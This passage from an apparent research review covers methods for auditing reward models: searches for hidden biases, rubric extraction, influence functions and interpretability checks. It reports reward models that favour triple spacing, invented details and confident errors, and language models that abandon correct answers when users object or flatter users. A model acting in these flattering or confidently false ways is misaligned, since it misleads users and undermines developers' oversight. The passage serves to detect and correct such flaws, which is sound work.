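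All three rewriters could still share a side effect, such as smoothing a small model's clumsy prose. Wang and colleagues told them not to correct mistakes. But they compared each rewrite with the original response, so a shared side effect would not cancel out, as it can with Reber and colleagues' double rewrite. GPT-5 mini rated how well a sample of the pairs isolated the intended attribute, and gave at least 95% of each rewriter's sampled pairs 9 or 10 out of 10, though some of the rewrites it rated were its own.

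### From one typo to triple spaces

Wang and colleagues were most surprised that Skywork-V2 gave higher scores to political answers with three spaces between words. None of the sampled responses had this spacing, but one contained a typo, which eventually led the search to the spacing.

| Step | Attribute | Change in score | Judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
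| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first two attributes lowered the score, but the search kept them, probably because the judge almost never preferred them, which made them hard to beat on both measures at once. A rule that dropped every attribute with a negative R would have ended this line of search at the first step.

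In the final test, triple spacing raised the score by 1.00 to 1.27 points, equivalent to a predicted preference of 73% to 78%, but the judge preferred it in 2% of pairs. People are very unlikely to want the extra spaces, so this is probably the clearest flaw on the list.

The preference also depends heavily on what the user asks. The team repeated the test on all 20 topics, with 240 comparisons for each. Triple spacing raised the score by 2.37 points for conspiracy beliefs and 2.31 for questions about the model's consciousness. It lowered the score by 2.20 for Python debugging, 2.34 for explanations of scientific concepts and 3.68 for workplace emails. Wang and colleagues note that conversational prompts asking for plain text showed the preference more often than not, but an email is also plain text, so the pattern remains unexplained. The average over the 20 topics is about 0.07, so an auditor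 who pooled them would have found almost no preference.

More ordinary preferences also vary by topic. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets, reformatting responses as lists altered the score by an average of 0.02 points, indistinguishable from zero. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it raised the score by 2.30 points, which corresponds to a predicted 91% preference for the list. Bold text raised the score by 0.39 points on the broad prompts and 1.04 on the how-to requests, while emoji lowered it on both. People may well want numbered steps in a how-to guide, so the preference for lists need not be a flaw. But an auditor who tested only the broad mixture would have reported that Skywork-V2 had no preference for lists.

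### When a confirmed description is too narrow

The attribute about unsourced quotations led Wang and colleagues to suspect that Skywork-V2 has a broader preference for false details. They wrote their own description of the attribute, instructing the rewriters to add specific, subtly false details about the made-up event without changing whether the response refused or complied. These details raised the score by an average of 2.52 points, about twice the gain from a quotation, but the judge preferred the responses containing them in only 15.6% of pairs.

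The model's preference for unsourced quotations was therefore real, but it was only one case of a broader preference for invented details. A developer who corrected the scores for quotations could have left the rest of that preference in place. Wang and colleagues conclude that auditors should read the edited pairs even for attributes that pass every test, because the search may have found only an example of the bias or something that accompanies it.

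Skywork-V2's preference for invented detail may be part of a broader preference for confident statements. *One Bias After Another* tested Skywork-V2 and four other reward models on questions with known answers. Each answer came in a direct version and a version that began by admitting uncertainty. All five models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with the admission. Their accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was the uncertain one. A model that rewards confidence in general could easily reward confident descriptions of events that never happened.

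Several other confirmed attributes may also raise the score only because Skywork-V2 scores a bare refusal lower than a refusal followed by almost anything. Many of the original responses in the paper's examples are bare refusals, such as "I can't help with that." The rewritten version adds a sentence about seeing a professional or about common mistakes, and the score rises. The rewriters had instructions to keep the length about the same, but any added sentence at least doubles a response that short. Adding a neutral sentence of equal length instead would show whether the sentence's content matters. Added text can't explain the result for triple spacing, which changes only the layout.

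### What the search can miss

Finding nothing in 13 of the 20 topics could mean that Skywork-V2 has no serious flaws there or that the search missed them. Wang and colleagues investigated by planting biases and checking whether the first step, in which a language model reads scored responses, would propose them.

The team planted three preferences, one at a time: for opening with a word such as "Sure" or "Certainly", for section headings, and for lists. The same reward model served as both scorer and judge. When a response had the planted attribute, the team added a fixed amount to the scorer's score and subtracted the same amount from the judge's. It then added random noise to both scores to represent everything else that affects them.

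The language model often proposed the planted attribute even when the bonus was very small compared with the noise. This is encouraging, but it also suggests that some proposals were guesses about what tends to matter in responses, based little on the scores. Guessing does little harm when later tests remove the wrong guesses. But it works best for familiar attributes, and all three planted attributes were familiar.

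The frequency of the attribute mattered more. The language model did best when many of the sampled responses had the attribute and many did not, because there was little to compare when nearly all or nearly none had it. Each success rate came from only ten trials, so an observed rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 24% to 76%. The test also covered only the proposals, so it doesn't show how many planted biases would have survived the later rounds.

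The search gets around this limit through variation between rounds, as the triple spaces illustrate. To measure how much this variation helps, the team compared three versions of the search, each testing 320 attributes per topic.

| Rounds of testing | Variations per surviving attribute |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 1 | None (64 initial proposals, each with 4 variations written before any testing) |

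Counting validated attributes would reward a search for finding the same bias in ten wordings. The team therefore gave each attribute less credit the more it resembled a stronger one:

diversity-adjusted strength = sum of R(A) × (1 − similarity to the closest attribute with a higher R)

The five-round version did best, followed by the three-round version and then the single-round version. The comparison produced validated attributes in only six topics, and the team ran each version once. The ranking is plausible, but Wang and colleagues say more runs would be needed to establish it.

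### The judge as the standard

Because a candidate counts only if the judge objects to it, the search can't find flaws that the judge shares. This matters most for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three earlier LLM judges chose sycophantic responses far more often than people did, and differed from people even more on length and vagueness. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 has any of the same biases, it would have treated the matching candidates as merits, and the search would have discarded them. It did object to praising conspiracy believers for their vigilance, so it recognizes at least some flattery.

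LLM judges have many biases of their own. In *BiasScope*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search on seven open models acting as judges. A larger model rewrote wrong answers to add a known bias, the judge explained why it had preferred them, and the larger model checked the explanations for signs of further biases. The search validated 14 to 48 biases per judge. These counts are generous, because a bias counted if it raised the judge's error rate on a test set by any amount. But the test set has objectively correct answers, so the result does not depend on a second judge's preferences. Within one family, the number of biases fell from 48 to 19 as the models grew from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. A much stronger judge like Claude Sonnet 4.5 may therefore have fewer, though four of five leading models did no better than guessing on a harder benchmark the team built the same way.

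The criterion also misses attributes that don't affect the judge's preference. Ending a Python answer with "Hope this helps!" raised Skywork-V2's score by about 0.9 points, whichever model did the rewriting. The judge preferred each version exactly half the time, so the phrase did not count as a bias. Yet a developer probably wouldn't want to reward it, and a policy could easily add it to every answer. Wang and colleagues' definition covers only preferences that are harmful according to the judge, which leaves out others that people don't want rewarded.

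When a question has a known correct answer, that answer can replace the judge. *One Bias After Another* used grade-school math problems to test how response length affects reward models' choices. The paper compared an incorrect answer with a correct one of similar length, and then with a padded version of the correct one that averaged 477 words instead of 171. An unbiased model should choose the correct answer equally often in both cases. All five models failed. The oldest rewarded padding, while several newer ones penalized it so much that they more often preferred the incorrect answer. The paper suggests that developers had overcorrected for the familiar bias toward long responses. Wang and colleagues included high-school math problems in their search but reported no bias there.

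### Condensing a reward model into a rubric

A list of separate flaws gives little idea of what a reward model values overall. OpenAI researchers attempted such a summary in March 2026. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe ARGO, a method that searches for a written rubric that makes an LLM judge choose as the reward model does. It looks for the rubric that minimizes

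average of KL(reward model's preference probability, judge's preference probability given the rubric)

If the reward model gives the first response in a pair a 90% chance of winning, the KL divergence is about 0.01 for a rubric that leads the judge to 85%, and about 0.23 for one that leads it to 60%.

A language model writes candidate rubrics, and a judge applies each to a set of response pairs. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to write rubrics that agree with the reward model. Between rounds, ARGO revises the language model's instructions based on which attempts worked.

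Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models trained on ratings from different groups. Population A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, and Population B was made up of experts who knew OpenAI's policies well.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Finished code or lists, acceptance of the user's premise, a confident and affirming tone | Direct answers, short refusals, one well-chosen clarifying question |
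| Penalized | Refusing to guess, abstract explanations, excessive caution | Invented specifics, false claims to have done something such as sending an email, menus of options |

The rubric for Population A also ranks usable content above accuracy, describing such content as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies." Sodhi and colleagues warn that training on this signal could encourage flattery and confident errors. Skywork-V2's preference for invented details suggests that the danger is not limited to OpenAI's raters. But the comparison does not show that expertise caused the rubrics to differ, because the two groups also saw different prompts and responses.

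In a separate test on web pages, ARGO found that a reward model gave more weight to content and layout than to whether a page worked. It preferred one page with an attractive layout even though the buttons were broken. The raters had compared the pages by appearance, so the model may have learned their preferences accurately, but using its score to measure overall quality would be a mistake.

For Population A, rubrics trained on the reward model's labels reached about 76% accuracy on held-out pairs, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained on the users' original choices. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out noise in those choices, leaving a clearer pattern for a rubric to describe. But elsewhere they define accuracy as agreement with the reward model. If they used that definition here too, the first set of rubrics had an advantage, because they were both trained and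 graded on the reward model's labels. The gap is therefore poor evidence that a rubric learned from the reward model describes people's preferences better.

Even with the better rubrics, the judge disagreed with the reward model on about a quarter of pairs. The rubrics probably miss some preferences that are specific to certain topics, because ARGO writes one rubric for a whole domain. For example, Skywork-V2's preference for triple spacing nearly cancels out across topics, so a line about it in such a rubric would barely improve the judge's agreement with the reward model. If no response in the data had triple spaces, the line would not improve agreement at all.

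A rubric can also omit a preference that the judge already has. If the judge and the reward model both favor flattery, they will agree on flattering responses even if the rubric doesn't mention flattery, so adding a line about it won't raise the rubric's score. The best rubrics for Population B may have made such omissions harder to notice. Early versions contained detailed rules, such as a cap on the total score for an invented citation. Later versions dropped most of these rules and agreed with the reward model more often, but they largely left it to the judge to weigh the criteria, and a reader can't inspect how it does so.

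The agreement score applies to the rubric as a whole, so an individual line may describe a feature that only tends to occur alongside something the reward model rewards. Auditors could check each line by comparing responses before and after an edit, for instance by adding a menu of options to a direct answer and seeing whether the reward falls.

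## Tracing a preference to the training examples behind it

A developer who knows that Skywork-V2 rewards invented details still doesn't know why. If the model learned this from its preference data, the developer could look for the responsible pairs and correct or remove them.

Influence functions estimate which training pairs changed the reward model's score for an output. These may not be the output's training neighbours, the pairs most similar to it. Suppose a reward model scores a rambling answer about surfing above a short, correct one. The closest training neighbours will probably be other pairs about surfing or travel, but the model may have learned to reward rambling from pairs on unrelated topics, such as recipes or taxes, in which the longer answer won.

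Finding neighbours is simple and takes less work than measuring influence. The auditor runs the output and every training pair through the reward model, records the activations (the numbers that one of the model's layers produces), and lists the pairs whose activations are closest to the output's.

### What an influence function calculates

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to study how much a fitted model depends on single data points. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, when the previous record was an image model with 300 million. Min and colleagues adapted the calculation to preference pairs:

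influence of pair i = −∇L_val · H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

The last term, ∇ℓᵢ, is the gradient of the loss on training pair i. It points in the direction that raises that loss fastest, so training on the pair pushes the model's weights the opposite way. H is the Hessian, which describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the push in directions where the loss curves sharply, because moving the weights far in those directions would raise the loss on the other pairs. ∇L_val is the gradient of the loss on a validation set, a small collection of pairs whose labels the auditor trusts.

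A positive influence means that the validation loss would rise if pair i counted slightly more, which makes the pair suspect.

For the Bradley-Terry loss, the gradient is

∇ℓᵢ = −(1 − pᵢ) × (∇r(x, y_w) − ∇r(x, y_l))

where pᵢ is the probability the reward model gives to the labelled choice. The factor 1 − pᵢ is why confident mistakes change the weights the most.

In an invented example, a reward model has two weights, one for accuracy and one for length. Both weights start at zero, so every p is 0.5, and the curvature is 1 in both directions. The validation set is a single pair in which the winner is one unit more accurate and one unit shorter.

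| Training pair | Winner minus loser (accuracy, length) | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer wins, equally accurate | (0, 2) | +0.50 |
| Shorter answer wins, equally accurate | (0, −2) | −0.50 |
| More accurate answer wins, same length | (1, 0) | −0.25 |
| More accurate and longer answer wins | (1, 2) | +0.25 |

The calculation doesn't use the topics of the pairs. The last row shows that a correctly labeled pair can still look harmful. This happens because the validation pair favors the shorter response, and training on this pair affects the model's preference for length more than its preference for accuracy.

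### Making the calculation affordable

Min and colleagues' reward models had 42 million trainable weights, so the Hessian would have nearly two quadrillion entries. They used DataInf, an existing approximation that gives each training pair a simple curvature matrix that is easy to invert, then averages the inverses instead of inverting the average. This gives a different result (the inverses of 1 and 9 average 0.56, while the inverse of their average is 0.2), but it reduces the problem to dot products between gradients.

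The gradients for 100,000 pairs would take up 15.6 terabytes, so the team compressed them. They shuffled the 42 million numbers in each gradient, flipped the signs of about half at random, and added the numbers up in 65,536 bins. The random signs make unrelated numbers cancel on average, so dot products between the compressed gradients stay close to the originals. This cut storage to 24.4 gigabytes. Compressing the 100,000 gradients took 11.1 hours and the influence calculation another 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for DataInf alone. At that speed, compressing a dataset the size of Skywork-V2's 26 million pairs would take about 2,900 hours.

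### Finding labels that researchers had reversed

To test the method, the team planted biases in Anthropic-HH, a dataset in which people chose the more helpful of two chatbot responses. They then trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B, using 15,000 pairs for each. To plant a length bias, they labeled the longer response the winner in a fifth of the pairs, which reversed 6.56% of all labels. To plant a sycophancy bias, they had two language models rate every response's sycophancy from 1 to 5, then reversed 4.17% of labels in favor of the more sycophantic response.

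For each bias, they then ranked the training pairs by influence, using a validation set that opposed it. One set contained 2,629 pairs in which the shorter response had won, and the other 171 in which the less sycophantic response had won. The table gives each method's AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen reversed pair as more suspect than a randomly chosen untouched one, with 0.5 being the score for guessing.

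| Pairs ranked by | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Low confidence in the labelled choice | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Uncertainty between the two responses | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Distance from the nearest validation pairs | 0.582 | 0.533 |
| Distance from the validation set's average (Mahalanobis) | 0.576 | 0.560 |

The two distance methods did little better than guessing, even though the team reported the best of the model's 32 layers for each. Reversing a label doesn't change the text of either response, so a reversed pair probably still looks much like the pairs around it. The confidence ranking uses only the factor 1 − p from the gradient formula. Influence did much better than that ranking, so it did more than list the pairs the model got wrong.

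At the same rate of false alarms, influence also caught more reversed labels than GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro did when asked which response was more helpful. The smallest margin was 5.3%, over GPT-4o on length.

Even with an AUC of 0.8, an auditor would have to read many pairs to find the reversed ones. To catch 80% of the reversed length labels, the auditor would have to flag about 5,500 of the 15,000 pairs, and only about 790 of those would be reversed. For sycophancy, the auditor would have to flag about 7,800 pairs to catch 500 reversed labels. Some of the other flagged pairs may also be mislabeled, since the original labels were far from perfect.

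### Suspect labels in real data

Min and colleagues therefore repeated the ranking on Anthropic-HH with its original labels. Four people, including two of the paper's authors, judged the 100 most suspect pairs and 100 random ones without seeing the labels. A pair counted as mislabelled if the judges preferred the response the original rater had rejected.

| Pairs | Mislabelled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
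| Length, 100 most suspect | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length, 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Sycophancy, 100 most suspect | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Sycophancy, 100 random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

This is the best evidence that the method finds real errors, since nobody had planted them. The length ranking raised the share of mislabelled pairs from 13% to 47%, while the sycophancy ranking started from a much higher rate and raised it by a smaller factor. But in each case more than a third of the most suspect labels were correct, so a developer who reversed all 100 would introduce dozens of new errors. The survey also doesn't show why the original raters chose as they did. A rater may have picked a long, inaccurate answer because it was long, or because they missed the mistake.

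Correcting labels is useful only if the retrained reward model improves. In the experiment with planted length bias, the team flipped the labels of the most suspect 9.84% of pairs and retrained the model. The table splits the validation pairs by whether the shorter or the longer response won, and its last column combines the two groups, weighted by size.

| Training labels | Accuracy, shorter response won | Accuracy, longer response won | Combined |
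|---|---|---|---|
| With planted bias | 49.9% | 44.9% | 47.1% |
| After relabelling | 64.1% | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| Original | 58.5% | 41.8% | 49.0% |

Accuracy rose by 14 points where the shorter response had won and fell by 7 where the longer one had. Combined accuracy is no better than guessing in any row, even with the original labels, which is surprising for a reward model trained on 15,000 pairs. Relabelling clearly changed how the model treated length, but these figures don't show that it improved the model.

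The sycophancy results are more encouraging. Combined accuracy rose from about 64% to 70%, compared with 68% for the original labels. In both experiments, however, the pairs with the largest gains were the ones the team had used to choose which labels to reverse, so gains on new data could be smaller.

### How the validation set determines the result

When Min and colleagues replaced the length validation set with pairs that the longer response had won, the AUC dropped to 0.202. This is far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and it means the reversed pairs now ranked among the most helpful. An influence function has no built-in definition of bias, so the auditor has to choose validation labels that oppose the bias.

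The validation pairs must also resemble the training data. When the team used 145 pairs from HelpSteer2 in which the shorter response was more helpful, the AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.620. The number of pairs can't explain the drop, because 50 pairs from Anthropic-HH had been enough for nearly full performance. HelpSteer2 has more varied prompts, from single keywords to instructions with many steps, and its responses come from a newer model.

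This makes influence functions poorly suited to finding a bias nobody suspects. An auditor who hasn't thought of triple spaces won't build a validation set that labels normally spaced responses as better. But if a search like Wang and colleagues' has already found the preference, its edited pairs could serve as that set, with the normally spaced version labelled as better.

An auditor with no specific suspicion can instead use a general sample of labels from trusted experts. Training pairs that conflict with those labels for any reason should then rank as suspect. Min and colleagues simulated an expert, Alice, who labelled 432 pairs, and a less skilled rater, Bob, who labelled 8,218. Both judged responses by a weighted sum of correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Alice's weights penalized verbosity, while those of all five versions of Bob rewarded it.

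The team split Bob's pairs into a more and a less suspect half, then fitted new weights that best separated the two. Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8% from about 73%. Using nearest neighbours or Mahalanobis distance in the same procedure lowered it. A general validation set can therefore expose a bias that nobody specified, although the simulation listed the four possible attributes in advance. In a real dataset, a person would have to read the suspect pairs and notice what they share.

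A test on real labels gave a weaker result. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries. Their 100 validation pairs were random, so they were not chosen to counter a particular bias. Removing the most harmful 10% of the training pairs raised accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs.

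Gradient similarity, which leaves out the Hessian, was about as good as random choice at finding harmful pairs, but better than influence at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30% of pairs it ranked most helpful reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the 30% that influence ranked most helpful reduced it only to about 56%. The experiment was small, and the reward model was given the summaries without the posts they summarized, so it couldn't have learned to reward accurate summaries.

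### When resemblance works better

Influence easily beat resemblance in Min and colleagues' tests, but Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found the opposite for chatbots in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned Llama 2 on 20 harmful examples and 230 harmless ones, which was enough to make it answer most harmful requests, then looked for the training example most responsible for each harmful answer. The top-ranked example was harmful 7.3% of the time with DataInf, an influence method, and 97.7% of the time with matching by activations. For an answer about insider trading, DataInf ranked advice on recycling paper highest, while the closest match by activations was a guide to stealing someone's identity.

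The two findings are compatible. Instructions for one crime resemble instructions for another, so a search for similar training examples can find the cause. The same search would miss a reversed label on an example about toothache that affects how the model rates an answer about surfing, because the two texts are not alike. An auditor could therefore start with similar examples when the suspected cause has recognizable content, such as invented citations, and use influence estimates when it lies in how people labelled ordinary text.

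Li and colleagues give three reasons why influence estimates fail. The inverse Hessian is only approximate, fine-tuning often stops before the weights reach the minimum that the formula assumes, and a change in the weights need not produce a matching change in behavior. All three could affect reward models too.

Large gradients can also mislead an auditor. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a small language model to answer a nonsense word with another nonsense word, then tried to trace the habit to the outputs that had earned a planted bonus. Ranking training steps by gradient size alone found the right ones at more than four times the chance rate, and in two of three training runs it matched or beat every method that targeted the habit. Other results changed between runs with identical settings. Before trusting a list of influential preference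 pairs, an auditor should therefore also rank the pairs by gradient size alone and repeat the analysis on a second trained copy of the model.

### Deleting the examples at the top of the list

Influence describes the effect of a tiny change in one example's weight, but a developer usually wants to delete many examples at once. Two studies from 2026 suggest that influence estimates predict the effect of such deletions poorly. Both studies concern chatbots fine-tuned on written responses, so their results may not carry over fully to reward models.

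Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, looked for training examples that affected whether a model admits that a question has no known answer. For four models, they deleted the most influential 2.5% of the training data or doubled its weight. The effects were small, inconsistent, and sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. Rewriting the responses in those same examples changed the models' behavior as intended, and by much more than rewriting random examples did.

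The ranking had thus identified examples that were useful to change, even though it poorly predicted the effect of deleting them. For preference data, the closest equivalent to rewriting an example is reversing its label, as Min and colleagues did. Reversal trains the model toward the opposite preference, while deletion only removes the example's original influence.

*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, by Rosser and Lee, tested seven behaviors that the language model OLMo 3 showed after fine-tuning, including bold formatting and telling users that their feelings are valid. They scored 25,000 training examples with several methods, removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25%, and retrained the model. For every behavior except refusing harmful requests, removing these examples generally worked no better than removing random ones. Only about 0.2% of the examples paired "valid"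 with a word like "feelings", yet removing 10% of the data didn't make the phrase less common in the model's answers.

They tested the methods on an easier problem with a known cause. Half of the 12,000 training examples gave risky financial advice, and training on them made the model give harmful answers on other subjects. Each method selected 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method | Share of the risky examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
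|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Influence (an approximation called EK-FAC) | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Probe (a classifier trained on activations) | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| A language model reading each example | 97.3% | 0.0% |

Influence took the most compute of these methods and barely beat random choice. Reading the examples worked best because the cause was obvious on sight. The failures on OLMo 3 are therefore probably due more to the behaviors being traced than to the methods. Rosser and Lee found that training on coding problems alone also produced most of those behaviors, and they suspect that the model had already learned them as part of a general assistant style.

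Rosser and Lee's most surprising result, that removing all bold markup from the training examples left the model using bold as often as before, is less certain. A commenter on their post reported that the model's use of bold did fall in a quick replication that removed bold from the right examples.

### Preferences that no single pair explains

Preference data can also teach a bias that no individual pair shows. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied how often OLMo 3 abandons a correct answer after a user objects. The rate rose from 12% to 32% when the model's developers trained it on about 260,000 preference pairs. They used direct preference optimization, which applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the policy without a separate reward model.

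Only 11 of those pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in. The winning responses were no more agreeable than the losing ones. When just one response in a pair accepted a user's false premise, that response won 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 pairs that another attribution method rated most responsible for the behavior did not reduce it either.

The cause was which models had written the responses. In half of the data, a large Qwen model wrote every winner and a small one wrote every loser, and the large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. When the team reversed the labels, so that the small model's responses won, the rate fell to 0.6%. Each pair apparently reflected the habits of the models that wrote it only slightly, but the effect added up over tens of thousands of pairs. A reward model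 trained on such data might learn the same tendency, though Blank and colleagues did not test one. An auditor could check for it by comparing the models that wrote the winners and losers, without reading any pairs.

Flattery in human preference data can also be hard to locate because agreeing with the user is sometimes appropriate. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three such datasets and found that the preferred responses were only slightly more validating on average. The largest differences often appeared where agreement was appropriate. Using a validation set that counts all agreement as a fault would therefore mark many good labels as suspect.

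### Preferences from before preference training

Some preferences don't come from the preference data, such as the leanings toward "freedom" or "love" that Christian and colleagues traced to the base models. Sycophancy may also come partly from outside this data. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three benchmarks to measure sycophancy at each training stage of three open language models. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

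For OLMo 3, this seems to conflict with the rise from 12% to 32%. But the two teams used different questions and objections, and on Yang and colleagues' test of whether models give in to users, the model scored 60.5% before preference training and 63.8% after it. So where a behavior appears to originate can depend on how researchers measure it. Neither team tested reward models, but developers often build them from language models that have been fine-tuned on written responses and haven't yet gone through preference training. A reward model could therefore inherit a preference for agreement from the language model it was built from.

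An influence ranking scores every pair, so some pairs always come out on top, even when the preference was inherited and its source isn't in the preference data. A reader may well find a plausible explanation in those pairs anyway. Testing copies of the reward model saved early in training helps to avoid this mistake, because later pairs can't have caused a preference that was already there. If the preference appears only later, the auditor can correct the suspect labels, retrain, and compare the result with a model retrained after the same number of changes to random pairs.

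## Patterns in top examples that do not hold: the BERT neuron study

Readers can make the same mistake with the examples at the top of a score ranking. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how easily this happens in a study of BERT, a Google language model that turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. Researchers call each position in the list a neuron and its value for a given sentence an activation. They often interpret a neuron by collecting the sentences that activate it most and looking for what those sentences share.

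The team did this for neuron 221 with sentences from three sources.

| Source | Sentences searched | What the top sentences looked like |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | Questions about the meaning of songs |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | Historical events, each beginning with a date |
| Online novels | 198,085 | A character taking something out of a coat, pocket or briefcase |

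Each list is convincing by itself. An analyst who saw only the Quora questions would probably report that neuron 221 detects questions about songs, and nothing in those questions would suggest otherwise. Bolukbasi and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion.

### Patterns along random directions

To find out how common the illusion was, the team added a fourth dataset, also from Wikipedia, and showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top ten sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten along a random direction, or ten sentences picked at random. To rank sentences along a random direction, the team chose 768 random weights, one per neuron, and used them to compute a weighted sum of each sentence's activations. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-ranked or random.

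| Set of ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Average sentences fitting the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) | 3 | 2 | 6.80 |
| Top ten along a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) | 0 | 6 | 6.89 |
| Random sentences | 4 of 29 (14%) | 14 | 11 | 5.05 |

The annotators found far fewer patterns in random sentences than in neurons' top sentences, so they were not just imagining them. But they found patterns as often for random directions as for neurons, and those patterns fit as many sentences. A clear pattern in the top ten is therefore poor evidence that a neuron represents that pattern. They also found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets.

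Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the BERT paper gives no confidence intervals. With so few sets, the 95% intervals are about 61% to 91% for neurons, 66% to 91% for random directions and 5% to 31% for random sentences. Neurons and random directions both clearly differ from random sentences, but the study could have missed a moderate difference between neurons and random directions.

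### Where the patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the datasets. Each of the four datasets covers a narrow part of English, and BERT places them in largely separate regions of its 768-dimensional space. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's dataset with high accuracy. The sentences farthest along a direction therefore come from a different region in each dataset. Their activations may also differ. When the team compared datasets two at a time, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in only 38% of cases, so an activation in one dataset's top ten could be mid-range in another.

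Separate regions explain why the patterns differ. To explain why patterns appear at all, the team points to BERT's tendency to place similar sentences close together. If the sentence farthest along a direction is about algebra, its neighbours are probably about algebra too, and they rank high because they are nearby. Sentences about algebra can then fill the top ten even if sentences don't become more mathematical along the rest of the direction.

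The team tested this explanation by comparing the top sentences' similarity to one another with their similarity to their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the two was 0.026 when annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 when they had not. This supports the explanation, but both overlaps are too small to show that it accounts for most of the patterns.

Some of the patterns probably also depended on who was annotating, since one annotator reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another reported 1.6.

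BERT has directions with consistent meanings, but the top ten sentences are a poor way to find them. The team divided each dataset into fifths by a neuron's activation and counted how often common words appeared in each fifth. On Quora, for example, "quick" became steadily rarer as the activation of neuron 275 rose. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs had a word that became steadily more or less common as activation rose, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% did so in all four datasets, which is still far above chance.

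### From a neuron to a reward score

A reward model's score has the same mathematical form as an activation along a direction. The model's output layer, which *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) calls a scalar value head, usually computes

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Here h is the final hidden state, the list of numbers that the rest of the network produces for prompt x and response y. As in the LAION predictor, training sets w, and b if there is one. The highest-scoring responses are therefore those farthest along the direction w, and an auditor who reads them is doing what the annotators in the BERT study did.

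The BERT study did not test reward models, so this is an inference, and the comparison is limited. A network may not use a random direction for anything, and Shi and colleagues point out that testing a description on other datasets can't show whether it does. With a reward model, the auditor already knows that w determines the score, so only the description of what w rewards is in doubt. Training has also adjusted the network to separate preferred responses from rejected ones, so the reward direction may have a more consistent meaning than a random direction in BERT.

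An accurate reading of the top examples can still give an incomplete description. Suppose a reward model adds 2 points for an apology and 1 point for each exact figure. In a dataset of customer complaints, where many responses apologize and few contain figures, the top ten will all contain apologies. If the dataset is encyclopedia questions instead, and no responses apologize, the top ten will be those with many figures. An auditor who used only one of these datasets could therefore miss one of the model's two preferences.

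Nearby examples can mislead an auditor more seriously. If a reward model scores one group of recipes highly because they give clear steps, similar recipes will probably score highly too, and an auditor who reads the top ten may conclude that the model prefers cooking. This may explain the LAION predictor's high scores for street scenes by two French painters, since CLIP probably gives these pictures similar embeddings.

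### Naming the features inside a preference model

Researchers can also divide a network's hidden state into parts and try to name each one. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained for this purpose. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe how it approximates a hidden state as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

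Training reduces the error of this approximation while keeping most of the z values at zero for any given text. Each direction d is called a feature, and its z is the feature's activation. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one recognizable concept. The features come without names, so a person or a language model usually names them by reading the examples that activate them most. These names can therefore describe patterns that do not hold beyond those examples, as in the BERT study.

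*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (Riggs, 2024) applied the method to an open preference model (another name for a reward model) with about 7 billion parameters, trained on Anthropic-HH. Riggs used autoencoders, each with about 32,000 features, for six of the model's layers and studied the 2,000 preference pairs with the largest score gaps. He used a fast approximation to pick out the 300 features most likely to affect the reward, then removed each in turn and measured the change in score. He named features from the texts whose scores changed most and wrote new texts to test the names.

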